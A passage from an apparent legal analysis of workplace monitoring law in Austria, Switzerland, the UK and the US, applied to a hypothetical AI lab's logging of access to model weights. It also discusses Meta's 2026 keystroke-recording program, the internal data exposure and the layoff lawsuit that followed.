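If Larkfield introduced a log without the consent it needed under section 96a, the measure would be void and unlawful, and the council could sue to have the system stopped or removed, as the Supreme Court held in JUSLINE's *RS OGH 2006/6/29 6ObA1/06z* (2006). Either side may cancel an agreement under section 96 at any time and without notice unless it sets a duration, so Larkfield should ask for a fixed term for its administrators' session recordings. In a workplace without a council, it would need consent from each employee affected by a measure that touches dignity.

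In Austria, software that searches the logs may require a works agreement even if the logs themselves do not. The country's trade union federation, ÖGB, objects in *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026) to "Smart Reports", an Anthropic feature that lets companies analyse how their staff use AI and, with some settings, attribute the results to individuals. The federation says that recording work performance through work tools requires a works agreement. It is an interested party, but its position is a good guide for Larkfield to what a works council in Vienna would object to first.

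### Switzerland: monitoring things rather than behavior

Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Swiss Labour Act prohibits systems intended to monitor employees' behavior at work. Its second paragraph allows systems needed for other reasons, as long as they do not harm employees' health or freedom of movement. *Technische Überwachung am Arbeitsplatz* (2015), a brochure from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), counts system logs and spyware as monitoring systems, but not door badges or records of when people enter and leave a building. All four of Larkfield's logs must therefore satisfy the second paragraph.

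The Federal Supreme Court has read the prohibition narrowly. In a 2004 case, a company that sold and serviced fire extinguishers had put satellite trackers in the cars of its 15 field staff. Kanton Luzern's *GPS-Überwachung von Mitarbeitenden* reports that the court considered a system forbidden only if its sole purpose was to control behavior. Other systems must be proportionate. The trackers could help prevent theft, but so could milder measures. The court accepted only one of the company's six arguments, which was that the trackers could help show that staff had visited customers. It sent the case back to establish whether managers could follow the cars live, which might have made the system disproportionate.

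Amédéo Wermelinger, the canton's data protection commissioner, wrote in the commentary that even the sixth argument was weak, since a parked car does not prove that anyone has serviced an extinguisher. Wermelinger suggested putting a chip in the extinguishers, so that the company would check the equipment instead of the employee. Larkfield's traffic cap follows the same principle, because it measures the data leaving the building regardless of who is at the keyboard.

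Swiss courts have been more willing to accept hidden cameras that guard cash. Omnilex, a collection of case law, describes a 2009 ruling in which the Federal Supreme Court accepted a hidden camera in a room with a till. The camera mainly filmed the till, and employees were there only occasionally and briefly. In another case, the court accepted a hidden camera that a company installed where it kept its cash, after 22 thefts in about nine months. The camera ran only outside office hours, and the company deleted the footage after seven days.

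The court was much stricter about computer surveillance. A regional civil protection organisation suspected its chief instructor of misusing its IT systems and secretly installed spyware. According to Walder Wyss' *Swiss Federal Supreme Court rules against monitoring of an employee's internet use* (2013), the program ran for three months and regularly took screenshots. The court found the surveillance unlawful and the evidence unusable, so the immediate dismissal was unjustified (Tribunal fédéral, *Licenciement immédiat injustifié à l'issue d'une surveillance informatique*, 2013). The employer had a specific suspect, which might have helped it in Germany. SECO goes further than the court and regards solving crimes inside a company as a matter for the police alone. This is hard to reconcile with the camera rulings, but Larkfield should still call the police earlier in Zurich than in Munich.

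The value of the weights helps Larkfield justify routine logs. The more important an asset is to a company's survival, the more monitoring SECO accepts of the people who handle it, and it permits constant video surveillance where a company stores very valuable objects. An access event log is much less intrusive than such surveillance. The *Leitfaden Internet- und E-Mailüberwachung am Arbeitsplatz*, a guide from the federal data protection commissioner (EDÖB), describes ordinary internet and email logs as records of who did what and when. The accepted practice is to identify employees in specific cases without constantly evaluating the logs by name, so Larkfield's coded alerts and a sealed command log on the weight servers should be acceptable. Recording the two administrators while they use emergency powers resembles the video surveillance that SECO permits. Recording everyone's screens is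 closer to the spyware case, and a routine keystroke log would probably be rejected.

Larkfield must not use any of these logs, including their timestamps, to assess behavior. In the Tribunal administratif fédéral's *A-3323/2024* (2025), a federal employee accused a manager of unlawful surveillance for comparing the times when the employee had created objects in mapping software with the working hours the employee had entered.

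Larkfield must inform the engineers and hear their views before starting a log, but SECO's conditions for a new system do not include their agreement. An employer that skips the hearing must switch the system off and remove it. Prinz and Dehmelt write in *Überwachung von Mitarbeitenden* that employers must be able to show the labour inspectorate that a monitoring system is permissible. The inspectorate can demand to see all the records. The engineers cannot waive Article 26 in their contracts.

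### How the five countries compare

If Larkfield runs one logging system for all its offices, the strictest country's rules can determine what the system records. If the Vienna works council vetoes session recording, the company must turn the feature off everywhere, exclude the Vienna accounts or give the Vienna engineers no administrator powers. The last option is probably the easiest.

| Country | Veto or consultation | Security exemption | Consequence of breach |
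|---|---|---|---|
| France | Consultation only | None | A court can suspend the tool; possible fine and loss of evidence |
| Italy | Union agreement, or a labour inspectorate permit | Asset protection is a permitted purpose but not an exemption; the exemption for access and attendance tools probably does not cover weight logs | Criminal offence |
| Netherlands | Consent, which a court can replace | None | The council can have the decision declared void |
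| Austria | Veto if the system touches human dignity; otherwise usually consent, which a conciliation board can replace | None, although security needs affect what is typical for a job | The measure is void; the council can sue to have the system removed |
| Switzerland | Hearing only | Security can justify a proportionate system | The employer must remove the system; courts may exclude the evidence |

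## United Kingdom rules and the proposed duty to consult

Larkfield's ten London engineers have less say over logging than their colleagues in any of the countries above. British law gives no staff body a veto over monitoring and does not generally require employers to consult staff before introducing it. The engineers' protection comes mainly from the UK GDPR, the rules on intercepting communications and the ICO. In summer 2026 the government asked whether it should add a duty to consult.

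### Security logs and the new crime ground

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and according to the ICO all its data protection provisions are now in force. The Act lists the security of network and information systems as an example of a legitimate interest, while the EU GDPR mentions it only in a recital. This establishes that Larkfield has a legitimate interest in logging, but the company must still show that each log is necessary and weigh it against the engineers' rights.

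The Act also created a separate ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a short list of purposes, including national security, emergencies and the detection, investigation or prevention of crime. An employer that relies on this ground does not have to weigh the interests involved, because Parliament has already done so. The processing must still be necessary, and the employer must still inform staff, collect no more data than it needs and assess high risks.

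To use this ground against weight theft, Larkfield has to show that taking weights is a crime, which is not obvious. English law does not treat confidential information as property that someone can steal. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who got an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. The UK, unlike Germany, also has no general offence of taking trade secrets.

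Other offences fill much of the gap. The Fraud Act 2006 punishes people who dishonestly abuse a position of trust for gain, and its explanatory notes give the example of a software company employee who clones products to sell them. The National Security Act 2023 covers trade secrets taken for a foreign power. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access, but an engineer who copies only files they are allowed to read could argue that the access was authorised.

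The crime ground can therefore probably support monitoring aimed at an insider who plans to sell the weights or pass them to a foreign state. It fits poorly when an engineer copies a file to a personal folder for convenience, which breaks Larkfield's rules but is hardly a crime. The access event log records both, along with thousands of ordinary reads. A lab could reasonably reply that the ground expressly includes prevention and doesn't require a suspect. But this argument would help Larkfield little, because the access event log should pass the balancing test anyway, and routine keystroke capture fails on necessity, which the crime ground still requires. The choice of ground matters most for session recording, where necessity is arguable and the balancing test could go against the company.

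Larkfield would do better to base its routine logs on ordinary legitimate interests and keep the crime ground for investigations where the facts point to an offence. If an employer monitors workers to detect crime, the ICO also requires it to identify a specific condition in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018, such as preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

The amended UK GDPR also has rules on decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the employer must tell them about it and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to step in. An alert that locks an engineer's account for an hour until an analyst reviews it probably has no such effect, but a lock that lasts for weeks and makes the engineer lose a project probably does. An analyst who confirms every lock without reading the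 log entries would not be meaningfully involved.

### Intercepting messages at work

Britain's interception rules apply alongside data protection law. The case of Alison Halford, a senior police officer whose employer had listened to calls from her office, strongly influenced these rules. CMS Law-Now's *Does Big Brother have a future* (1999) reports that the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of her right to private life, because she could reasonably expect privacy on a private line. British law at the time did not regulate interception on an employer's internal phone system.

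The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 now governs the interception of messages. Broadly, a person intercepts a message by making its content available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient while it is in transit or stored on the system. A company that controls its own network commits no crime by intercepting messages on it, but the sender or recipient can sue if the company had no lawful authority. Consent provides that authority only if both the sender and the recipient give it. Larkfield could ask its engineers for consent, but it could not realistically ask everyone who writes to them.

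Employers therefore usually rely on regulations from 2018, which replaced a similar set from 2000. These allow a business to monitor or record communications for listed purposes, including preventing or detecting crime and investigating unauthorised use of its systems. The business must target communications relevant to its work and make all reasonable efforts to tell users of the system that it may intercept their communications.

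Larkfield's access event log raises no problem here because it records that an engineer read a file and contains no message. The command log is only slightly riskier. The Act defines communications broadly enough to include signals from a person to a machine, but the engineer sends commands to Larkfield's own server, so the company is the intended recipient.

Session recording is different if the protected desktop includes chat, because an analyst can then read messages between other people. Larkfield would need to rely on the regulations for that. The regulations would not easily cover a device that decrypts and stores all web traffic, including private webmail, because some of those messages, such as an engineer's message to a doctor about a scan, have nothing to do with the business. Both the engineer and the doctor could sue. A keystroke log may not count as interception, since it copies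 text before the engineer sends it, but that would not help Larkfield much because the UK GDPR applies either way.

The duty to inform users also affects secret investigations. Larkfield should now tell its London staff that investigators may read work messages in defined circumstances, because if it first told them after it suspected someone, the notice would warn that person.

### Assessing the risk and asking the engineers

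The Information Commissioner's guidance is the most detailed British source on workplace monitoring. It isn't binding, and the ICO is reviewing it because of the 2025 Act, so parts may change.

The ICO gives keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing that requires a DPIA, and recommends one for lower-risk monitoring too. During the assessment, an employer should ask workers or their representatives for their views and document them, or record a good reason for not asking. This is the closest the London engineers currently come to a right to be consulted. Larkfield can ignore their objections, but it will have to explain why if an engineer later complains to the ICO.

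Engineers may also notice mistakes that the security team has missed. The ICO warns that a system set to the wrong time zone can produce misleading records. Larkfield stores its logs in California, so a file that a London engineer opens at 9:30 a.m. could be logged as opened at 1:30 a.m. and trigger an alert for night-time access.

### Traffic data before content

The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* advises employers to look at data about communications before reading the messages themselves. In its example, a recruitment agency suspects staff of passing commercial secrets to a competitor. The agency uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, and only then monitors them further. An employer can do the same with email, for example by opening only messages sent to rival companies. Employers should also consider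 not monitoring some channels, such as emails to union representatives.

Suppose Larkfield learns that someone in London may be sending weight files to a competitor. It could first list which of the ten accounts sent more than 10 gigabytes out of the network that week. If only one did, it could check where the data went. It could then open that engineer's messages to that destination only if the transfer was still unexplained, and nobody would read the other nine engineers' mail.

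This order works particularly well for model weights. A thief can encrypt a file so that an investigator can't read it, but a 48.2-gigabyte transfer is hard to hide in a traffic record. It works less well for small secrets. An engineer could describe the model's design in a two-page email, which would look like any other short email in a traffic record.

The ICO suggests that data loss prevention tools block suspicious transfers as an alternative to detailed traffic monitoring, much as the Article 29 Working Party did. The employer could also send the worker to a page to request a review of the block. If a London engineer tried to upload a weight file to outside storage, Larkfield could stop the upload and ask for an explanation. The ICO considers network monitoring riskier if the employer analyses the data to draw conclusions about workers, which would include predicting which engineer is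 about to resign.

### The server room and the keyboard

One example in the guidance closely resembles a log of access to model weights. An employer lets only certain workers into a server room and uses swipe cards to record when they enter and leave. If someone steals equipment or accesses information without permission, the employer can check who had access at the time. It doesn't use the records for anything else, such as evaluating performance.

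The access event log for a protected folder of model weights is similar to the card-reader log for a server room. The ICO accepts that such records can be an important part of an employer's security, but warns that they also let the employer know about workers' movements. The warning applies more strongly to Larkfield, because an engineer can leave far more log entries than a technician who enters a server room twice a day. Larkfield can rely on the server room example only if it limits managers' access to the log as strictly as the employer in the example does.

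The comparison helps less with the more detailed logs. Session recording is closer to a camera inside the room, and the ICO thinks employers can justify continuous video only in rare circumstances, in areas of particular risk where people expect little privacy. Recording the two administrators' emergency sessions on the weight servers might meet that standard, but recording everything on a laptop that an engineer uses at home would not, because the ICO considers expectations of privacy significantly higher there.

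The ICO classes data from keystroke monitoring as behavioral biometric data where a worker's manner and rhythm of typing make them identifiable. Biometric data are special category data if an employer uses them to identify or authenticate someone. Larkfield would therefore need a special category condition for a program that compared an engineer's typing rhythm with earlier samples. A program that saved only the typed text would not use biometrics, although the text could still reveal an illness.

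Such a program could improve security by detecting when a stranger is using an engineer's account, and it wouldn't have to store the text anyone types. Larkfield might ask the engineers for explicit consent, which the ICO accepts for biometric sign-in if workers who refuse can use something else, such as a PIN, without disadvantage. Larkfield could offer engineers who refuse an hourly tap on the physical security key. But if the key is secure enough for them, it is hard to see why the others need the typing check.

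The ICO's conditions for covert monitoring resemble the German ones. Employers should use it only when they have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct and telling workers would threaten the investigation. Senior management should authorise the monitoring, which should be as short as possible and normally exclude personal emails. Unlike the German keylogger rule, the British guidance does not expressly require suspicion against a named person. Larkfield should still apply the German rule in London, because a secret keystroke log on ten laptops would be hard to describe as strictly targeted.

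The ICO also considers a customer's demand insufficient to justify monitoring, which matters when an outside reviewer asks a lab for more detailed logs.

### What the government proposed in 2026

The UK government consulted on workplace monitoring technologies from 8 July to 30 September 2026 in its paper *Make Work Pay* (2026). The paper cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity. Estimates of monitoring in general range from 20% to 85%, probably because surveys define it differently. Any new rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

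The proposed definition covers digital tools, with or without AI, that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers and their activities, or to make decisions based on that information. All four of Larkfield's levels fall under this definition, including the access event log. The government acknowledges that monitoring can strengthen security, and lists security and fraud prevention among its possible purposes, but does not propose an exemption for either purpose.

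The first of three options is a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. If a worker won a claim such as unfair dismissal and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the employment tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25%, but a breach alone would not entitle anyone to sue. The government's example is an employer that introduces keystroke logging without a clear explanation and then relies on the data to dismiss someone. If a London engineer won £40,000 in such a case, Larkfield might have to pay up to £10,000 more. The code would probably not cost Larkfield anything if it recorded all ten engineers' keystrokes but never dismissed anyone.

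The second option is a legal duty for employers to consult and negotiate with a trade union or, where there is none, elected staff representatives. Employers would have to seek agreement but would not have to reach it. The third option is non-binding guidance, which the government could update quickly but employers could ignore.

The UK government lists several arguments for a duty to consult workers. Workers may spot inaccurate data, bias or false assumptions about their jobs before a system is in use. They may trust monitoring more if they know what it records and why, and early consultation may prevent grievances and tribunal claims. A duty would also apply to employers who would not consult voluntarily.

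The arguments against the proposed duty to consult are mostly practical. If the duty defined monitoring broadly, employers would have to consult over harmless tools, but a narrow definition would tempt them to stay just outside it. Existing consultation duties suit single events such as mass redundancies, whereas monitoring is often introduced through pilots and updates. Small firms may lack the staff to negotiate, and long talks could delay useful technology. Parliament would also have to pass a new act before the duty could apply.

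Larkfield might add a field to the access event log in March, lower an alert threshold in May and introduce AI software to search the entries in July. One question in the paper is whether "significant" changes should require new talks. The AI software should count as significant, since it changes what the company can learn from the same entries, but the extra field may not.

The lack of a security exemption matters more to a lab than to most employers. The time limits the government suggests for consultation include one, three and six months, and a lab that discovers a new way to steal its weights can't wait that long to start logging for it. But a general exemption would be too broad, because an employer can describe almost any monitoring as security, including a keystroke log. It would be better to let an employer start a narrowly defined emergency log immediately and consult within days,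 as in the emergency clause of Larkfield's Munich agreement.

### Why the outcome is still open

In September 2025 Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said the government had "committed" to making new monitoring technology subject to consultation and negotiation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). The 2026 paper is less definite. It states no settled preference among the three options and treats doing nothing as a legitimate outcome.

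The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, quoted the original pledge in its response, *Make Work Pay*, and cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the Prospect union. More than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) submitted examples from the postal, telecoms, technology and financial sectors. According to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the union argued that monitoring damages workers' health and makes them more likely to leave, which also costs employers money. Unions have an interest in a duty that would give them a say, but the survey suggests that voluntary consultation often fails.

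The government has promised a response, but there was no sign of one by early December. *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 3 December 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

### A duty to talk compared with a German veto

Even if the government chose the duty to consult, Larkfield could switch on the command log in London without the agreement or binding ruling it needs in Munich. It would first have to explain the log, listen to objections and negotiate seriously. The proposed British duty is closer to French consultation, except that French courts can suspend a tool. The UK government suggests that remedies could focus on procedure, for example through awards to affected workers, instead of blocking the technology.

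Some of the paper's questions include stricter rules as possible answers. One would bar an employer from proceeding without agreement in specified high-risk cases, and another would suspend a tool until the employer has consulted properly. If the government required agreement without a way to override a refusal, British staff would have a stronger veto than a German works council, which a conciliation committee can overrule. The paper mentions outside mediation, but a mediator can't impose a result. Such a veto seems unlikely because the main proposal doesn't require agreement.

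Under the proposed duty, an employer would also need someone to negotiate with. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked for recognition at Google DeepMind in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. The company refused to recognise the two unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

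On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. The application concerns about 1,000 staff according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on a report in WIRED, or 1,200 according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon. Google has separately let Prospect recruit at its UK offices under a new right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), but access does not give a union the right to negotiate.

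The staff campaign at Google DeepMind mainly concerns military contracts, and winning the vote might not give the unions a say over logs. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a company spokesperson said the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Statutory recognition covers only those subjects unless the two sides agree on more. A recognised union could ask the company to discuss who reads its weight-access logs, but the company could decline. The proposed duty would require the company to negotiate before introducing a new log.

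## United States rules and Meta's keystroke-recording program

In the United States, a private employer can lawfully do much of what European law forbids, including routinely recording keystrokes on its own computers, as long as it tells its staff. No federal law requires it to choose the least intrusive measure that works. Larkfield's 18 engineers in San Francisco have narrower protections, mainly against secret interception, some uses of their data and spying on collective action. Meta's keystroke-recording program of 2026 shows how much monitoring these rules allow.

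### What federal law allows

The federal Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept the contents of a communication, but allows it if one party consents. Employers get this consent through a policy that staff sign or a banner they see at login, and courts often infer it when someone keeps using a system after clear notice. Larkfield may tell a San Francisco engineer to accept session recording or lose access to the weights. Such pressure would invalidate the consent under the GDPR, but American courts generally accept it.

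The notice still has to cover the monitoring the employer actually does. In *Watkins v L.M. Berry* (1983), a company had told its sales staff that it monitored sales calls, and a supervisor then listened to an employee's private call about a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that the employee had agreed only to the monitoring of sales calls, and that the supervisor could listen to a personal call only long enough to recognise that it was personal.

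The Act also lets a communication service provider intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. This provider exception suits a security team that inspects outgoing traffic for stolen model weights. It would hardly cover recording messages to train an AI model, so an employer doing that needs consent.

The Stored Communications Act protects messages that have already arrived. It exempts access authorised by whoever provides the service, so an employer can usually read mail on its own server, as an insurer did with an agent's email in *Fraser v Nationwide* (2003). The exemption does not cover accounts hosted elsewhere. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York held that a fitness company broke the Act by opening a former employee's private webmail with a password saved on its computer. A keystroke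 log would capture many such passwords, but Larkfield could not lawfully use them to open employees' private accounts.

Access event logs and command logs raise few problems under either act because they contain no messages between people. Even keystroke capture may fall outside the Wiretap Act. In *United States v Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a charge against a man who had attached a recorder to a keyboard cable, reasoning that the Act does not cover signals travelling from a keyboard to its own computer. Other courts have disagreed, but the question seldom matters once an employer has given notice.

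State law can be stricter. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. In *Kearney v Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied this rule to a brokerage that recorded calls between its Atlanta office and clients in California, although Georgia required only one party's consent. As in the UK, Larkfield could not realistically get consent from every outsider who writes to its engineers.

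### State notice laws

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

| State | Required notice | Main exception | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Written notice on hiring, acknowledged by the employee, and a posted notice | Managing the type or volume of traffic without targeting anyone, solely to maintain or protect the system | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
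| Connecticut | Written notice in advance and a posted notice | Reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, if monitoring may produce evidence | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
| Delaware | A notice on each day the employee uses company email or internet, or a single notice the employee acknowledges | Much the same as in New York | $100 per violation |

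These laws do not limit what an employer may record once it has given notice. If a Larkfield engineer moved to New York, the exception would probably cover the traffic cap, because the cap treats all accounts alike. The exception might not cover logs that include a user ID. The fines are trivial for an AI lab, but failing to give notice also weakens the lab's claim under the Wiretap Act that employees consented.

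### California's privacy act and its risk assessments

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since January 2023. Larkfield must tell its San Francisco engineers what it collects and why, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purposes. That limit is the closest American law comes to the GDPR's tests. Engineers can ask Larkfield to give them a copy of their data or delete it, but Larkfield can keep entries it needs for security. The act does not require consent or a works council's agreement.

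Since 1 January 2026, regulations under the act have required companies to do a risk assessment for certain kinds of processing. One is processing sensitive personal information, which includes passwords that give access to an account and the contents of messages not meant for the business. Another is using software to infer an employee's performance, reliability or behavior from systematic observation at work. Companies must assess new processing before it starts, and they have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way.

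Larkfield's access event log needs a DPIA in Munich but might not need an assessment in California. It probably would need one there if Larkfield added AI software that rates engineers' behavior from the entries. Session recording with a chat window and keystroke capture would almost certainly require an assessment. The assessment is meant to restrict or stop processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the company weighs these itself and its employees have no vote.

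### Biometrics, collective action and recent bills

Illinois requires written notice and a written release before a company collects a fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of an eye, hand or face. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The law would cover a webcam that checks faces at login, but probably not a program that recognises an engineer by keystrokes, because typing rhythm is not on the list. The ICO does treat typing rhythm used this way as biometric data.

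The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. An employer may not spy on such activity or create the impression that it does. Larkfield can run the same session recording for everyone who uses the weight servers, but it may not introduce recording because engineers started a petition, or search old recordings to find out who signed. In October 2022 the labor board's general counsel proposed a broader rule that would have presumed some intrusive monitoring unlawful, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

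California's recent attempts to go further have mostly failed. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. AB 1331, a bill against surveillance in places such as break rooms, did not pass the legislature that year. AB 1018, which concerns testing of automated decision systems, was still a proposal when the law firm Carlton Fields published *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026). The firm says new state regulations already forbid automated systems that have a discriminatory effect on employees because of disability or sex. In Illinois, a similar ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026. These rules and bills mostly cover decisions that employers base on data, and would do little to limit a log that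 nobody uses to judge performance.

### What Meta recorded

In April 2026, Meta told US employees about its Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which would record their computer use to train AI models, not for security. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that, according to a staff memo, the models struggled with basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help by doing their jobs. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work apps and websites. Meta promised to safeguard sensitive content and not to use the data for anything else.

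Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop. Bosworth also confirmed that the tool could record Gmail, and suggested that worried staff avoid opening personal email at work. When asked about a privacy review, he said the project had completed "the usual kind". Meta launched MCI after California's new regulations took effect, so it probably needed a risk assessment for its Californian staff before launch, but Bosworth's answer does not show whether it had one.

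Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found in late May that the list covered more than 200 apps and websites, and Meta confirmed the approximate number. Some employees complained that the tool had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. One of them analysed its log files with Anthropic's Claude and concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software. According to the analysis, this gave MCI access to code changes, visited web addresses, copied text and the times when computers went to sleep and woke up, all of which it stored unencrypted. Other employees reproduced the analysis. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details, so the conclusions remain allegations.

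The protest spread beyond internal forums in May, when employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in restrooms (Tech Newsday, *Meta employees protest tracking software as layoffs loom*, 2026). A petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June, when Meta began letting employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes and request exemptions (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Hale (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. American labor law protects this kind of organizing, but a tool that records email and chat could capture employees' discussions of it even if nobody at Meta was looking for them.

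### How European messages ended up in the data

Meta installed MCI only on US employees' devices, but it acknowledged in a question-and-answer document for staff that if a US employee chatted or emailed with someone abroad while the tool was enabled, the tool would capture that activity. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had notified employees outside the US about this and that the tool focused on how people used computers, not on what was on their screens.

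Meta also told staff that it "dissociated" the data from identifying employee information, so it could not look up or delete one person's data. This protects people less than it seems to, because the content of a message can still identify its author. An employer that can't find a person's data also can't honour that person's GDPR rights to access and deletion.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, told Paul and Sterling that Meta had said neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content "falls within the primary purpose of the tool". This statement about purpose does not establish what the tool collected. A lawyer at NOYB, an Austrian privacy group, argued that even indirect capture could violate the GDPR, partly because staff had written the messages for work and not for AI training. The Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation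 by 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). Meta's own document establishes that the capture occurred, but no regulator is known to have accepted the argument that it was illegal.

### The internal exposure and the suspension

On 18 June Meta discovered that employees could open databases of MCI data that they were not supposed to see. A first patch failed to secure them, Outlook Business reported in *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026), citing Reuters. On 22 June an engineer stated in an internal security notice that the databases had been open to anyone inside the company. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, Meta paused the program after many angry comments from staff.

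The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes the exposure to a fault in access permissions, not an outside attack. The exposure is well established, but it is unclear whether anyone took advantage of it. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data.

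In mid-September MCI was still suspended but had not been cancelled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. It had not said whether it ever used the recordings to train a model.

### The lawsuit over layoffs

On 13 July, 26 employees sued Meta in federal court in California over their selection for layoffs that affected about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta used AI systems, keystroke and activity data and performance rankings to choose whom to dismiss. Scores based on activity would count lawful absence as poor performance, because someone on medical or parental leave produces little activity, as Ortutay and Olson (2026) explain in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs*. The plaintiffs rely mainly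 on laws against discrimination and on the right to family and medical leave. Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

This does not prove that Meta broke its promise about MCI. According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part*, the complaint describes a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. MCI collected similar data, but other monitoring software can too. MCI is also unlikely to have been the main source, because Meta announced it in the week of 21 April and began the layoffs on 20 May. It could have supplied only about a month of recordings, though that would be enough to make an employee on leave look idle.

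On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs temporarily. The plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits, but money could later compensate for most of the harm they feared, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* (2026). Orrick found the decision harder for four plaintiffs on work visas and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them. On 24 August, he said that the record did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration, Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. These rulings and remarks concern temporary relief, so no court has decided whether Meta used keystroke data in the layoffs.

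Arbitration makes the public less likely to find out. Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had agreed to resolve disputes with their employer individually and confidentially. Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". He had to accept Meta's account because they had no evidence to rebut it.

### What the case means for weight-access logs

MCI is an imperfect guide to security logging because it recorded ordinary office work across hundreds of apps. Larkfield's access event log covers forty files, and a lab could fairly object that it would never collect as much as MCI did to protect model weights. But the capture of European messages and the failed permissions did not depend on why the recording was done, and both could happen with a security log too.

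If Larkfield recorded full desktop sessions in San Francisco, it would also capture what colleagues in Munich write in the chat window. Even the access event log includes data about Munich staff, because each line names the person who approved the request. A Munich engineer who approves ten San Francisco requests a day appears in 200 entries over twenty working days. Larkfield's parent company has promised to follow the Munich works agreement for all entries about employees there, so it has to search every field of the log for Munich staff. Filtering by laptop location would miss all 200 entries.

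A detailed log can also help a thief. Access events show who can open the weights, who approves whose requests and when few colleagues are online. A permissions fault like Meta's would expose this information to insiders, the people the log is meant to guard against. Larkfield should test whether an ordinary employee account can open the logs after every change to the system, including repairs, since Meta's first patch did not work. Deleting old recordings on time limits the damage if the test misses a fault, but Larkfield can be certain that data won't leak only if it never records it.

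The lawsuit shows why an employer should also log who searches the logs. Larkfield's Munich agreement already requires this, and nothing in American law prevents the company from doing the same in San Francisco. If an engineer dismissed after parental leave suspected that managers had used the access event log, the search record could help confirm or refute the suspicion. The record would be convincing only if managers could not edit it and had no other copy of the data to search.

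## How long logs may be kept and what else they may be used for

Old log entries can leak, and managers can misuse them, but reviewers may need them as evidence. Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, in Article 5, an employer may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires. Larkfield can comply by deleting an entry or by removing everything that links it to a person. Neither the GDPR nor its UK version sets a specific period. The ICO expects an employer to justify each retention period by the purpose of the data, and not to keep data in case it becomes useful later.

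### The periods that authorities have named

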